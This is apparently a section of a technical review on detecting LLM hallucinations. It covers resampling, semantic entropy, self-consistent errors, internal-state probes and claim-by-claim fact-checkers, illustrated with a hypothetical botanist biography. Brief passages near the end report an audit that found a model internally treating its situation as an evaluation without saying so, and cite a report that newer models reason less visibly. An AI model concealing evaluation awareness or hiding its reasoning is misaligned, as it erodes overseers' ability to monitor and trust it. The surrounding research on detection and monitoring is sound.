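This procedure was tested on 21 short biographies by GPT-4, whose subjects had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were wrong. Discrete semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better on one measure, the accuracy of the remaining claims once the most suspect 20% had been removed. The main source of error was poorly targeted questions, which sometimes missed obvious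 aspects of a claim. The experiment shows that the procedure can work, but with only 45 wrong claims from one model, it isn't a good guide to the error rate on other kinds of document.

If the original claim is counted along with the new answers, the entropy can fall even as more of the new answers contradict the claim. Suppose the original claim is Edinburgh. If two of the new answers are Leeds and one is Edinburgh, the four items split two and two, and the entropy is 0.69. If all three new answers are Leeds, the split is three to one, and the entropy falls to 0.56, although the model has contradicted the claim every time. An observer should look at the answers as well as the score.

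### What the model sees when it answers

In this procedure, the model answers from a prompt containing the user's original question, everything written before the claim, and an instruction to write the answer as the next sentence. The earlier text keeps the questions understandable, but including it is a serious weakness for detecting drift because it also contains the earlier errors.

The procedure would probably flag the error in claim 5 but not the one in claim 6, which builds on it. When the model answers a question about claim 5, the text so far contains only claims 1 to 4, which are correct. The model gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.4, so the chance that all three new answers are Edinburgh is 0.4³, or 6%. When it answers a question about the doctorate in claim 6, the text also includes "She took her degree at the University of Edinburgh", and the probability of Edinburgh is 0.97.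 The chance that all three new answers are Edinburgh, which gives an entropy of 0, is then 91%. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for follow-on errors, which is consistent with this.

SelfCheckGPT should do better here, because each new passage starts from the original request rather than from the faulty text. About 40% of the new biographies would put Pettifer's degree at Edinburgh, and most of those would give her an Edinburgh doctorate. Most of the others would give her a doctorate from somewhere else. Claim 6 would therefore look nearly as suspect as claim 5, provided the new biographies mention a doctorate. This is a prediction from how the two procedures work, not a measured result.

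An observer can get much the same benefit by asking questions without the preceding text and naming the subject in each, as in "Where did the botanist Joan Pettifer take her doctorate?" This works only if the questions don't repeat the error. Asking "Which Edinburgh professor supervised Joan Pettifer's thesis?" gives the model the wrong university again, so its answers may agree on a name.

### How many samples, and how strict a comparison

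Too few samples can miss real uncertainty. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, five samples will all contain it 33% of the time, ten samples 11% of the time and twenty about 1% of the time. However, Wang and colleagues took 40 samples and found that 5 or 10 gave most of the gain in accuracy, and Farquhar and colleagues say in their blog post that about five are plenty for semantic entropy. Entropy scores from different numbers of samples aren't comparable, since the highest possible value is 1.61 with five answers and 2.30 with ten.

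The temperature must be high enough for the model's uncertainty to show, because samples taken near zero will mostly agree even when the model is uncertain. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, and the semantic entropy experiments used 1. The exact setting made little difference in either case.

How strictly to group the answers matters more, and the right choice depends on the question. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. In another case the software made the opposite mistake, treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

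For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule: two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would have handled the BSkyB dates correctly. However, it can group different specific answers together if a vague answer comes first. If the first answer about Pettifer is "a university in Yorkshire", then "Leeds" and "Sheffield" both entail it and join its group, so the entropy is 0. If "Leeds" comes first, "Sheffield" starts its own group. Anyone using the looser rule should read some of the groups before trusting the scores, as the blog post recommends for any practical use of the method.

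According to the blog post, the whole method takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once. Part of that goes to comparing the answers. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison runs in both directions. Long texts take far more computation. The question procedure needs 216 new answers for the 12 claims about Pettifer, plus the calls that split the text and write the questions.

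### How the methods rank in 2026

Newer comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers to tasks from 17 datasets, covering question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Their main tests used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All the sampling methods used the same five extra answers, so they differ only in how they compare them. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models for some detectors.

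| Detector | What it uses | All tasks | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating from 0 to 1 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.58–0.83 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Lexical similarity | Shared wording among samples | 0.61–0.69 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.69–0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Contradictions with samples | 0.62–0.70 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of samples, with probabilities | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.51–0.62 |
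| Perplexity | Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.73 | 0.76–0.91 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.67–0.72 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.76–0.82 |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal states | 0.73–0.78 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75–0.83 |

On TriviaQA, which Farquhar and colleagues also used, semantic entropy came fairly close to its original results. It did worst on mathematics, where it was sometimes little better than guessing. The models wrote out full solutions, and two solutions that reach the same number by different routes don't entail each other. The method therefore probably treated many of them as different answers. In the 2024 tests, the models answered in one sentence. Li and colleagues also used half as many samples and a smaller model to compare meanings. Their results suggest that semantic entropy needs adapting for long answers, but they don't refute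 the original findings.

SelfCheckGPT did much better than semantic entropy on TriviaQA using the same samples, scoring 0.92 against 0.71 with Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the answer under test, while semantic entropy only measures how much the samples differ from each other. Only SelfCheckGPT's score therefore reflects whether the answer under test disagrees with the samples.

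All of these AUROCs somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. Li and colleagues used the test answers themselves to decide whether high or low values of each score count as suspect. A detector that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.40, would therefore appear as 0.60, and no AUROC in their tables is below 0.50. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, and some test sets were tiny. For one set of 33 programming answers, the 95% confidence interval for SelfCheckGPT's AUROC ran from 0.31 to 0.76. SAPLMA also had an advantage over most of the other detectors in the table because the researchers trained it on labelled examples from each dataset.

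The sampling methods were also slow. With Llama 3.2 3B, scoring up to 100 answers took about 4.5 seconds with perplexity, 11 with stated confidence, 174 with self-evaluation and 435 to 444 with the three sampling methods in the table. Perplexity was faster than the sampling methods and, on most of the models, more accurate, but it requires access to token probabilities.

Asking the model directly may be a better option than resampling with larger models. On Llama 3.3 70B, which Li and colleagues tested on seven of the datasets, self-evaluation averaged 0.74 and stated confidence 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT and 0.62 for semantic entropy. On the same datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, the best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.74 and stated confidence 0.68. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the change fits the earlier observation that P(True) improved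 with size. Neither benchmark tested a leading model of late 2026, so resampling can't be assumed to be the best black-box check for one.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation came first with an AUROC of 0.69, followed by self-consistency with 0.64. Semantic entropy gave slightly higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, when it should have done the opposite. Cherif reversed these scores to get the published AUROC of 0.53, which would otherwise have been 0.47. Cherif's explanation is that these small models tend to repeat the same misconception when they are wrong and to phrase their correct answers in more varied ways.

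This is weak evidence about larger models, and the pooled scores are hard to interpret. The models got 93% of the answers wrong on one set of questions, 74% on another and 2.5% on the third. A detector could score well by giving higher scores to the harder sets, without telling right answers from wrong ones within each set. On the ordinary search questions alone, self-evaluation scored only 0.56 and self-consistency 0.64.

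### Tasks with more than one good answer

Disagreement is evidence of error only if the question has one right answer. A model asked five times for a plan to reduce a shop's energy bills may propose better insulation, new lighting, a different tariff, a heat pump and shorter opening hours. All five plans could be sound, yet semantic entropy would be at its maximum for five answers, 1.61, and under SelfCheckGPT each plan might count as unsupported by the others.

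Summaries have a similar problem, because two accurate summaries of the same article can include different facts. In Li and colleagues' main tests, no detector had an AUROC above 0.70 on one-sentence news summaries, even among those that read internal states, and semantic entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56. The labels may partly explain these low scores, since the judge compared each summary with a reference that might have emphasised different facts.

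An observer can avoid this problem by resampling the facts behind the text instead of the text itself. If the energy plan says that new lighting would pay for itself in two years, the observer can ask for the price of the lamps, their power consumption and the cost of electricity, since these answers shouldn't change between samples. The observer has to leave out choices, such as whether to start with lighting or insulation. Someone has to decide which parts of the text are facts and which are choices, and mistakes lead to false alarms or missed errors.

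### Agents that change the world

Resampling also requires the second attempt to start from the same state as the first, which is often not the case for an agent. Suppose an agent handles a customer's complaint, issues a refund and reports that the customer was entitled to it. When an observer runs the task again, the account already shows the refund. The agent would then be right to refuse a second one, even though this disagrees with the first run. If it does issue another, the check has cost the company money. Agreement between the runs is no more reliable, because the agent may be following a note it left in the customer's file during the first run.

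The cleanest solution is to restore the original conditions before each attempt. This is easy with a programming task, where every attempt can start from a fresh copy of the files, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has already read. Even when a task only involves reading information, that information can change between attempts, for example when a website updates its prices.

A system can also sample the agent's next action several times before carrying any of them out. If four of five samples propose a refund and one proposes asking for a receipt, the system can pause before it spends any money. Li and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which a model chose a software tool and wrote the command for it without running it. AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 for the two versions of SelfCheckGPT and from 0.58 to 0.63 for semantic entropy. Their benchmark doesn't cover agents that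 act over many turns.

Taking five extra samples at each step of a 40-step run adds 200 calls to the model. Many disagreements would be harmless, since an agent can reasonably read the refund policy before or after the customer's account. It would make sense to resample only before actions that are costly or hard to undo.

Sampling the next action also has the same weakness as answering questions with the preceding text in view. If the agent misread the refund policy at step 3 and wrote that it allows 90 days instead of 30, every sample at step 20 starts from that note, so all five may propose the refund.

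## Errors that repeated sampling misses

Resampling exposes a wrong answer only if the model sometimes gives a different one. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered baseball each time, although he plays football. Errors like this are self-consistent, so a detector that compares samples can't distinguish them from correct answers that the model gives consistently.

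### Why agreement isn't proof

A resampling score depends only on what the model's answers mean and how often each meaning occurs. But a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. If it correctly answers "Hull" all ten times it is asked for Joan Pettifer's home town, and wrongly answers "Edinburgh" all ten times it is asked about her degree, both sets of answers have a semantic entropy of zero. No formula applied to the answers alone can give the two sets different scores, so agreement can't establish that an answer is true. Taking more samples or grouping them better measures the agreement more precisely but doesn't remove this limit.

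The obvious reply is that agreement can be good evidence without being proof. How good it is depends on how often the model agrees with itself when it is wrong:

odds of being right, given agreement = odds before sampling × (share of right answers that the model repeats ÷ share of wrong answers that the model repeats)

Agreement between repeated samples is a useful check only if the model rarely repeats its errors. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and, when sampled again, repeats 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Agreement then raises the odds that an answer is right from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, so a repeated answer is right 92% of the time. But if the model repeats 80% of its wrong answers, the odds rise only to 4.5 to 1, and a repeated answer is right 82% of the time, barely more than without the check.

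### How common repeated errors are

Repeated sampling misses most of the errors some models make. Darshan and colleagues sampled three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. They counted a question as wrong if none of the three answers contained the reference answer, and an error as repeated if at least two of the three matched. This is a much looser test than the one Tan and colleagues use for self-consistent errors, which requires 16 answers with the same meaning. LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 repeated 59% to 77% of their errors, depending on the model and the questions, while Dream repeated 16% to 30%.

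LLaDA got half of the TriviaQA questions wrong and repeated 77% of those errors. Even if two of its three answers had matched on every question in the other half, only 56% of the questions with a majority answer would have had a right answer among the three, compared with 50% of all questions. For Dream, the same calculation gives at most 77%. Checking for a majority answer can therefore help very little with one model and quite a lot with another. Both are diffusion models, which refine a whole answer over many passes instead of writing it from left to right, so that design doesn't explain the difference.

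Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

If a larger model makes fewer errors than a small one but just as many self-consistent errors, resampling detects a smaller share of its errors. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If the small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them self-consistent, the AUROC over all its errors is 0.80. If the larger model makes 40 errors, 20 of them self-consistent, the AUROC falls to 0.67.

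The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes the most likely answer even more likely. If a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.99. All 15 samples are then wrong 83% of the time, compared with 21% at a temperature of 1. Some of the errors they counted as self-consistent would probably have been inconsistent at a higher temperature.

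### How detectors perform on them

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on science and trivia questions, using answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built two test sets with the same number of errors, one in which every error was inconsistent and another in which every error was self-consistent. Some detectors used the model's answers or token probabilities. Another was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states for answers already labelled right or wrong.

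| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

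Semantic entropy goes from the best of the training-free methods to the worst on self-consistent errors, partly because of how it is calculated. When all 16 sampled answers have the same wrong meaning, their entropy is zero. Zero is the lowest possible score, so such an error can at best tie with a right answer that the model also repeats every time, and the AUROC on those samples can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight reported figures are slightly above 0.5, so the detector probably used different samples from those used to classify the errors. The other detectors' results are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. They all did worse on self-consistent errors too, which suggests that these errors resemble right answers in more than one way.

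Darshan and colleagues first used a score based on disagreement between the three samples. Its AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on scattered errors. They acknowledge that this score is almost the same quantity as the one that defines the two groups. They tried to remove this circularity by keeping the groups fixed and scoring the full responses by shared wording and by similarity of embeddings. Scattered errors were still easier to detect for every model and set of questions, by 0.13 to 0.29 with wording and 0.08 to 0.26 with embeddings. However, these scores still compare the same three samples, and responses that share an answer tend to share other words too.

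The strictest test, run on the two diffusion models, used a detector that examines a single answer instead of comparing samples. The detector was trained on features of the passes that produced the answer, such as how early each word became fixed and how confident the model was before that. For LLaDA, repeated errors were harder to detect than other errors on all three sets of questions, by 0.09 to 0.12 AUROC. For Dream, they were also harder to detect on all three, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. Repeated errors could still be detected, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, and the gap between them and other errors is much smaller than the raw comparison of samples implies.

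### Errors that no rewording corrects

An observer can also reword the question instead of repeating it. Kim and colleagues used rewording to sort the wrong answers of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and then tested 14 published methods on the original questions. They sorted the errors twice, first telling the models only to answer and then also inviting them to say "I don't know". They put uncorrected errors in a separate group if the model admitted uncertainty at least once.

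The table shows the average share of errors missed by the seven detectors that use some measure of uncertainty.

| How the researchers sorted the errors | No rewording corrects them | Some rewording corrects them | The model admits uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to answer | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| "I don't know" also invited | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors responded most to answers where the model wrote that it didn't know. This can make a detector look better than it is, because an answer containing "I'm not sure" already warns the reader, and flagging it adds little.

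Errors that no rewording corrects were the hardest for these detectors to find in the second sorting, but in the first, the detectors missed them about as often as errors that rewording corrects. One reason is that a model's answers can be wrong under every rewording and still vary. The model that answered Edinburgh, Glasgow, Durham and Glasgow about Pettifer's degree never gave the right answer, but resampling would easily reveal its uncertainty. An error that no rewording corrects is therefore not necessarily self-consistent, so Kim and colleagues' results on errors that resist rewording don't directly confirm Tan and colleagues' results on self-consistent errors.

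In the second sorting, an error counted as one that no rewording corrects only if the model still asserted it when allowed to say it didn't know. The detectors missed half of these errors, but that figure is imprecise because the errors made up only 4% of wrong answers and results varied widely across the seven detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

An observer with access to the same model could check an answer with little extra work by asking the question again and adding that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. In this experiment, that exposed most of the errors that no rewording could correct. But the experiment sorted only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a model would also switch to "I don't know" after answering correctly.

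### Errors built on earlier errors

A model can also become consistent partway through a text. When the prompt already contains claim 5 of the Pettifer biography, the model gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.97 for the doctorate in claim 6. If an observer asks about the doctorate ten times, the likeliest result is ten answers of Edinburgh, which happens 74% of the time, followed by nine answers of Edinburgh and one of Leeds, which happens 23% of the time. Nine to one gives a semantic entropy of

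−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33 nats,

compared with 1.03 for the ten answers about claim 5. An observer who flags anything above 0.5 would catch the first error and miss the one that follows from it.

Chakrabarti compared semantic entropy on the first unsupported claim in a series with its value on the follow-on errors directly after it.

| Qwen3 model | First errors | Their average entropy | Follow-on errors | Their average entropy |
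|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 763 | 0.365 | 4,588 | 0.264 |
| 1.7B | 737 | 0.296 | 2,754 | 0.204 |
| 4B | 708 | 0.306 | 2,110 | 0.203 |
| 8B | 650 | 0.255 | 1,448 | 0.167 |

There were nearly four times as many follow-on errors as first errors, but semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on them. A detector that uses semantic entropy would therefore give weaker warnings on the more common kind of error. The smallest model accounts for much of the difference in frequency. Follow-on errors outnumber first errors 6.0 to 1 in the 0.6B model and 2.2 to 1 in the 8B model.

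Chakrabarti sampled 25 fresh responses to the original prompt, not new continuations after the first error, so the experiment didn't test what the Edinburgh example describes, though these figures seem to confirm it. Software judged whether each response supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the entropy measures how the responses divide among those three verdicts. If 24 responses never mention a claim and one supports it, the entropy is 0.17, the same as the 8B model's average for follow-on errors. If two support it and 23 don't mention it, the entropy is 0.28, slightly above that model's average for first errors. One more mention in 25 responses could account for the whole difference. Follow-on errors may score lower simply because they concern more obscure details, which few other responses mention.

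Another measurement by Chakrabarti is closer to the Edinburgh case because it tracks the model's token entropy within a single response. For the 8B model, this entropy averaged 0.57 nats just before the first unsupported claim, rose to 1.39 as the claim began, and then settled at 0.63. Half of the increase disappeared in less than one token. The model's average divergence from a larger model fell more slowly and settled about 30% above its earlier level, compared with about 10% for token entropy. The model's uncertainty therefore returned almost to normal while the text still contained the error. Much of this drop is expected, though, because the rest of a name is easy to predict once it has begun.

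This may seem to conflict with the finding by Hägele and colleagues that errors become more random as reasoning gets longer. They had models attempt each task again from the beginning, so different attempts could make different mistakes early on and then build on them. An observer who samples after an early mistake gets only continuations of that mistake. The rule for adding entropies shows how both results can be true:

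H(degree and doctorate) = H(degree) + H(doctorate, once the degree is fixed)

In the Pettifer example, the first term is 0.94. The second is 0.13 if the model is equally sure of the doctorate whichever university it named first. Sampling from the beginning measures the total, 1.07, while sampling after claim 5 measures only 0.13. Long attempts can therefore differ greatly even though each one is confident and consistent from its first mistake onwards.

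Leaving the earlier text out of the prompt therefore helps only if the first error varies between samples. If the model wrongly says every time that Pettifer's degree is from Edinburgh, it will give Pettifer the same false career in every sample.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not make an error that one model always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6%. But Llama had five times as many parameters, so it could probably answer many of the questions that Qwen got wrong. Two models of similar ability may share more errors.

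Darshan and colleagues compared LLaDA and Dream, two models of similar size, on the 347 questions that both got wrong. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of them, Dream on 84, and both on 67. If repetition by one model were unrelated to repetition by the other, both would have repeated their errors on about 60. So on these questions, whether one model repeated its error was a poor guide to whether the other would.

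The size of the overlap depends on which model the observer starts with. Dream also repeated an error on 27% of the questions where LLaDA did, but LLaDA repeated one on 80% of the questions where Dream did. Samples from a second model therefore may not vary either, so the observer has to compare the two models' answers with each other. That comparison would miss cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and the published counts don't show how often this happened.

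Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to each of 1,000 questions, and 900 of the answers are right. A second model repeats 10 of the 100 wrong answers and disagrees with 90 of the right ones, so checking for disagreement flags 90 errors and 90 right answers. If the second model instead repeats 60 of the wrong answers, the check flags only 40 errors and the same number of right answers, and the other 60 errors look confirmed because both models give them. Models learn from much of the same public text, so their agreement is weakest as evidence of a correct answer where misconceptions are common.

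To detect self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, called the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's internal states instead of comparing answers. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on the verifier alone scored 0.81 when the verifier was either of two 3B models and 0.87 when it was either of two models with at least 70 billion parameters. Combining the two probes gave 0.84 to 0.88. With the largest verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination used only the verifier's probe.

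This method is useful to an observer who has only the text, because the verifier can be any open model the observer can run. But the probe needs training on answers that someone has labelled right or wrong. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether simply asking the verifier for its opinion would work as well.

### Reading internal activity

Kim and colleagues found that, among uncertainty-based methods, detectors based on internal states were the best at finding errors that no rewording corrects. These detectors found more of those errors than of the errors that rewording does correct. Detectors based on the model's verbal expressions of uncertainty were the worst, because a confident answer contains none.

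Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, designed a method specifically for errors that a model repeats. It adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model. It then measures how much this changes the gradient, which is the direction in which training would adjust the model's parameters to make its answer more likely. The score is

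S = |g| × (1 − similarity between g and g′)

where g is the gradient without noise, g′ is the gradient with it, and the similarity is the same cosine measure that software uses for embeddings. The idea is that a fact learned from many different texts should survive a small disturbance, whereas an error memorised from a few should not.

To test this, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed. Some of these stable answers were right and others wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, above chance because the agreement wasn't always perfect. The new method scored 0.70 to 0.78 and came first on all three question sets for both models, although its lead over the next best detector ranged from only 0.005 to 0.12.

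The method can raise false alarms, which is a problem for long factual texts. A model may have learned a rare but true fact from only one or two sources, so the fact can look as fragile as a memorised error. A biography of an obscure botanist would probably produce many of these false alarms. Liew and colleagues accept them as a consequence of being cautious.

Other tools turn internal activity into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original state. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model represented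 its situation as an evaluation but didn't mention this in its text.

Finding something that a model leaves unsaid differs from finding a factual error. If a model writes only Edinburgh, its internal activity may show that Leeds was also a candidate, but there may be no trace of Leeds if the model only ever learned Edinburgh. Consistent with this, probes detect self-consistent errors better than resampling does, but not as well as they detect inconsistent ones.

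Interest in tools that monitor a model's internal activity is growing, partly because the model's text may be becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey expects that people who read only outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems, and so considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these tools.

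### What a detector needs from outside

A theoretical result helps explain why the more successful remedies bring in outside information. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) imagine a detector that receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would ever produce any given statement. It must decide whether everything the model can produce is true. It has unlimited time and may change its verdict, provided that it eventually settles on the right one.

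Detectors usually can't meet even this generous standard. Suppose a model would assert every statement on an endless list, and either all of the statements are true or only a finite number are. A detector might decide after seeing a thousand true statements that the model makes no errors. But those thousand may be the only true ones, and if the detector keeps seeing only those, it has to change its verdict at some point. New true statements can then arrive until it has to change back. This can go on forever, so no detector can be right in every case.

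Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when a learner could work out from such examples which set of statements is the true one. The mathematician Dana Angluin showed in 1980 when that is possible, and few collections of possible sets meet her condition. (One example in the paper is mistaken. It presents the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as a collection where detection is impossible, but there the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the right set. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.)

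The result reverses if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. It then only has to check whether the model would produce any of them. Any error the model makes will eventually appear among these statements, and the detector will never raise a false alarm about a model that makes none.

This conclusion is weaker for practical work than the paper's title suggests. The theorem is about whether a model ever makes an error, not whether a particular answer is wrong. It allows unlimited time, and the positive result assumes that every false statement eventually gets a label, which amounts to a complete answer key. The theorem also doesn't estimate how many labels a useful detector needs. Karbasi and colleagues see it as support for training on human feedback, but it doesn't show that any realistic amount would be enough.

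Resampling gives a detector even less information than the impossible case does, because it supplies only the model's own answers and no statements known to be true. Tan and colleagues' probes detected self-consistent errors better after training on answers labelled right or wrong. Those labels came from comparing each answer with a reference answer, and more sampling from the model cannot provide that information.

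## Checking each claim against the evidence

Checking claims against evidence can catch even the errors that a model repeats in every sample. But the checker has to find the right evidence and read it correctly, and automated checkers often fail at both.

### The procedure

1. Split the text into claims that are small enough to be simply right or wrong.
2. Set aside anything nobody could check, such as opinions and plans.
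3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim in the sources provided, the record of the run or the web.
4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or neither.
5. Find the later claims that depend on the bad ones.

If the Pettifer biography had called her a gifted teacher, step 2 would exclude that sentence. At step 4, her obituary contradicts claim 5, and step 5 identifies claims 6, 7 and 11 as depending on it. Those claims may still be true, but each now needs its own evidence.

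Automated versions of the first four steps go back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a biography into short factual statements and reports precision, the share that a trusted source supports. The Pettifer biography would score 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. SAFE, from 2024, extended the method to other subjects by searching the web. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, checks that the claim is relevant, runs up to five Google searches and gives a verdict. This can take 13 calls for one claim, eight to a language model and five to the search engine, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that can be checked.

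The fact-checker in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) still follows FActScore's sequence of splitting, searching and judging. Newer systems mostly change how the search works. Zheng and colleagues trained a single model, EAVer, to run the whole process. It groups claims about the same person or event and judges a group directly if it is confident about every claim in it. Otherwise, it searches and writes a short note of what it found, which it can reuse for related claims.

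### How accurate the checkers are

Zheng and colleagues compared several checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with 6,954 claims that people had labelled. The table uses F1, which combines precision (here, the share of items given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of items deserving the label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last column averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The search counts are averages over this benchmark and a second one.

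| Checker | Searches per text | Unsupported claims accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0 | 90% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 42% | 72 |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% | 62 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 61 |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% | 65 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% | 65 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3 | 36% | 74 |

Even the best checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore ran on GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher average F1 than any of them without searching. A newer model may therefore matter as much as a better procedure. The figures cover only the claims that a checker extracted in roughly the same words as the human list, so a checker's score doesn't reflect false claims it never extracted.

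On harder material, the same tools can fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting supported claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from research reports written by AI agents. SAFE judged 55.9% of them correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. Roughly 60% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have been more accurate than using either tool. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported sentences. It reads snippets from search results, whereas the evidence for a technical claim is often spread through a paper.

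Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, retrieves documents, summarises them and then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. It was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1 it cost about $1.16 per sentence, or $232 for a report with 200 sentences to check. Checking related sentences in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per sentence, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

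People with doctoral-level expertise also found the task hard, correctly labelling 60.8% of a hidden set of test sentences when they worked alone on reports in their own fields. Most of those sentences contained planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds, in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI checkers. In the first of those rounds, a correct verdict from the checker led them to fix their own mistake in 22% of cases, and a wrong verdict led them to abandon a correct answer in only 3%. A checker may therefore be most useful as a source of evidence for a person to judge.

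An automated rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which it finds no evidence. For models that wrote long biographies, checking claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points. A rejection of claim 3, about Pettifer's father, might only mean that nobody has mentioned his job online.

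The 97% seems to conflict with VeriScore's poor result in the table. A likely explanation is that the two annotators judged claims on the available evidence, which tests how well VeriScore interprets that evidence, while the benchmark also tests whether it finds the right evidence.

Many benchmarks test little beyond matching text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, analysed the reasoning behind about 24,000 verdicts and found that most required only finding a passage that matched the claim. In one of their examples, a 7B checker rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the temperature as 212F. A 1B model trained to write out its reasoning accepted the claim, but also wrote that 100C was "equivalent to 100F".

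### DRIFT and the claim ledger

Checking every sentence in an agent's run would produce many false alarms, because an agent looking for an answer tries out names and ideas that it later drops. DRIFT, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, designed for research agents, distinguishes between trying an idea and relying on it. A language model does the work in several passes over the question and the run:

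1. The Claim Keeper lists the claims that matter to the answer. For each one, it records where the claim first appears, where the agent first relies on it and which later passages use it.
2. The Support Seeker grades the evidence in the run. Support is direct if the run establishes the claim, weak if a decisive link is partial or unchecked, missing if there is no support, and conflicting if the evidence contradicts the claim.
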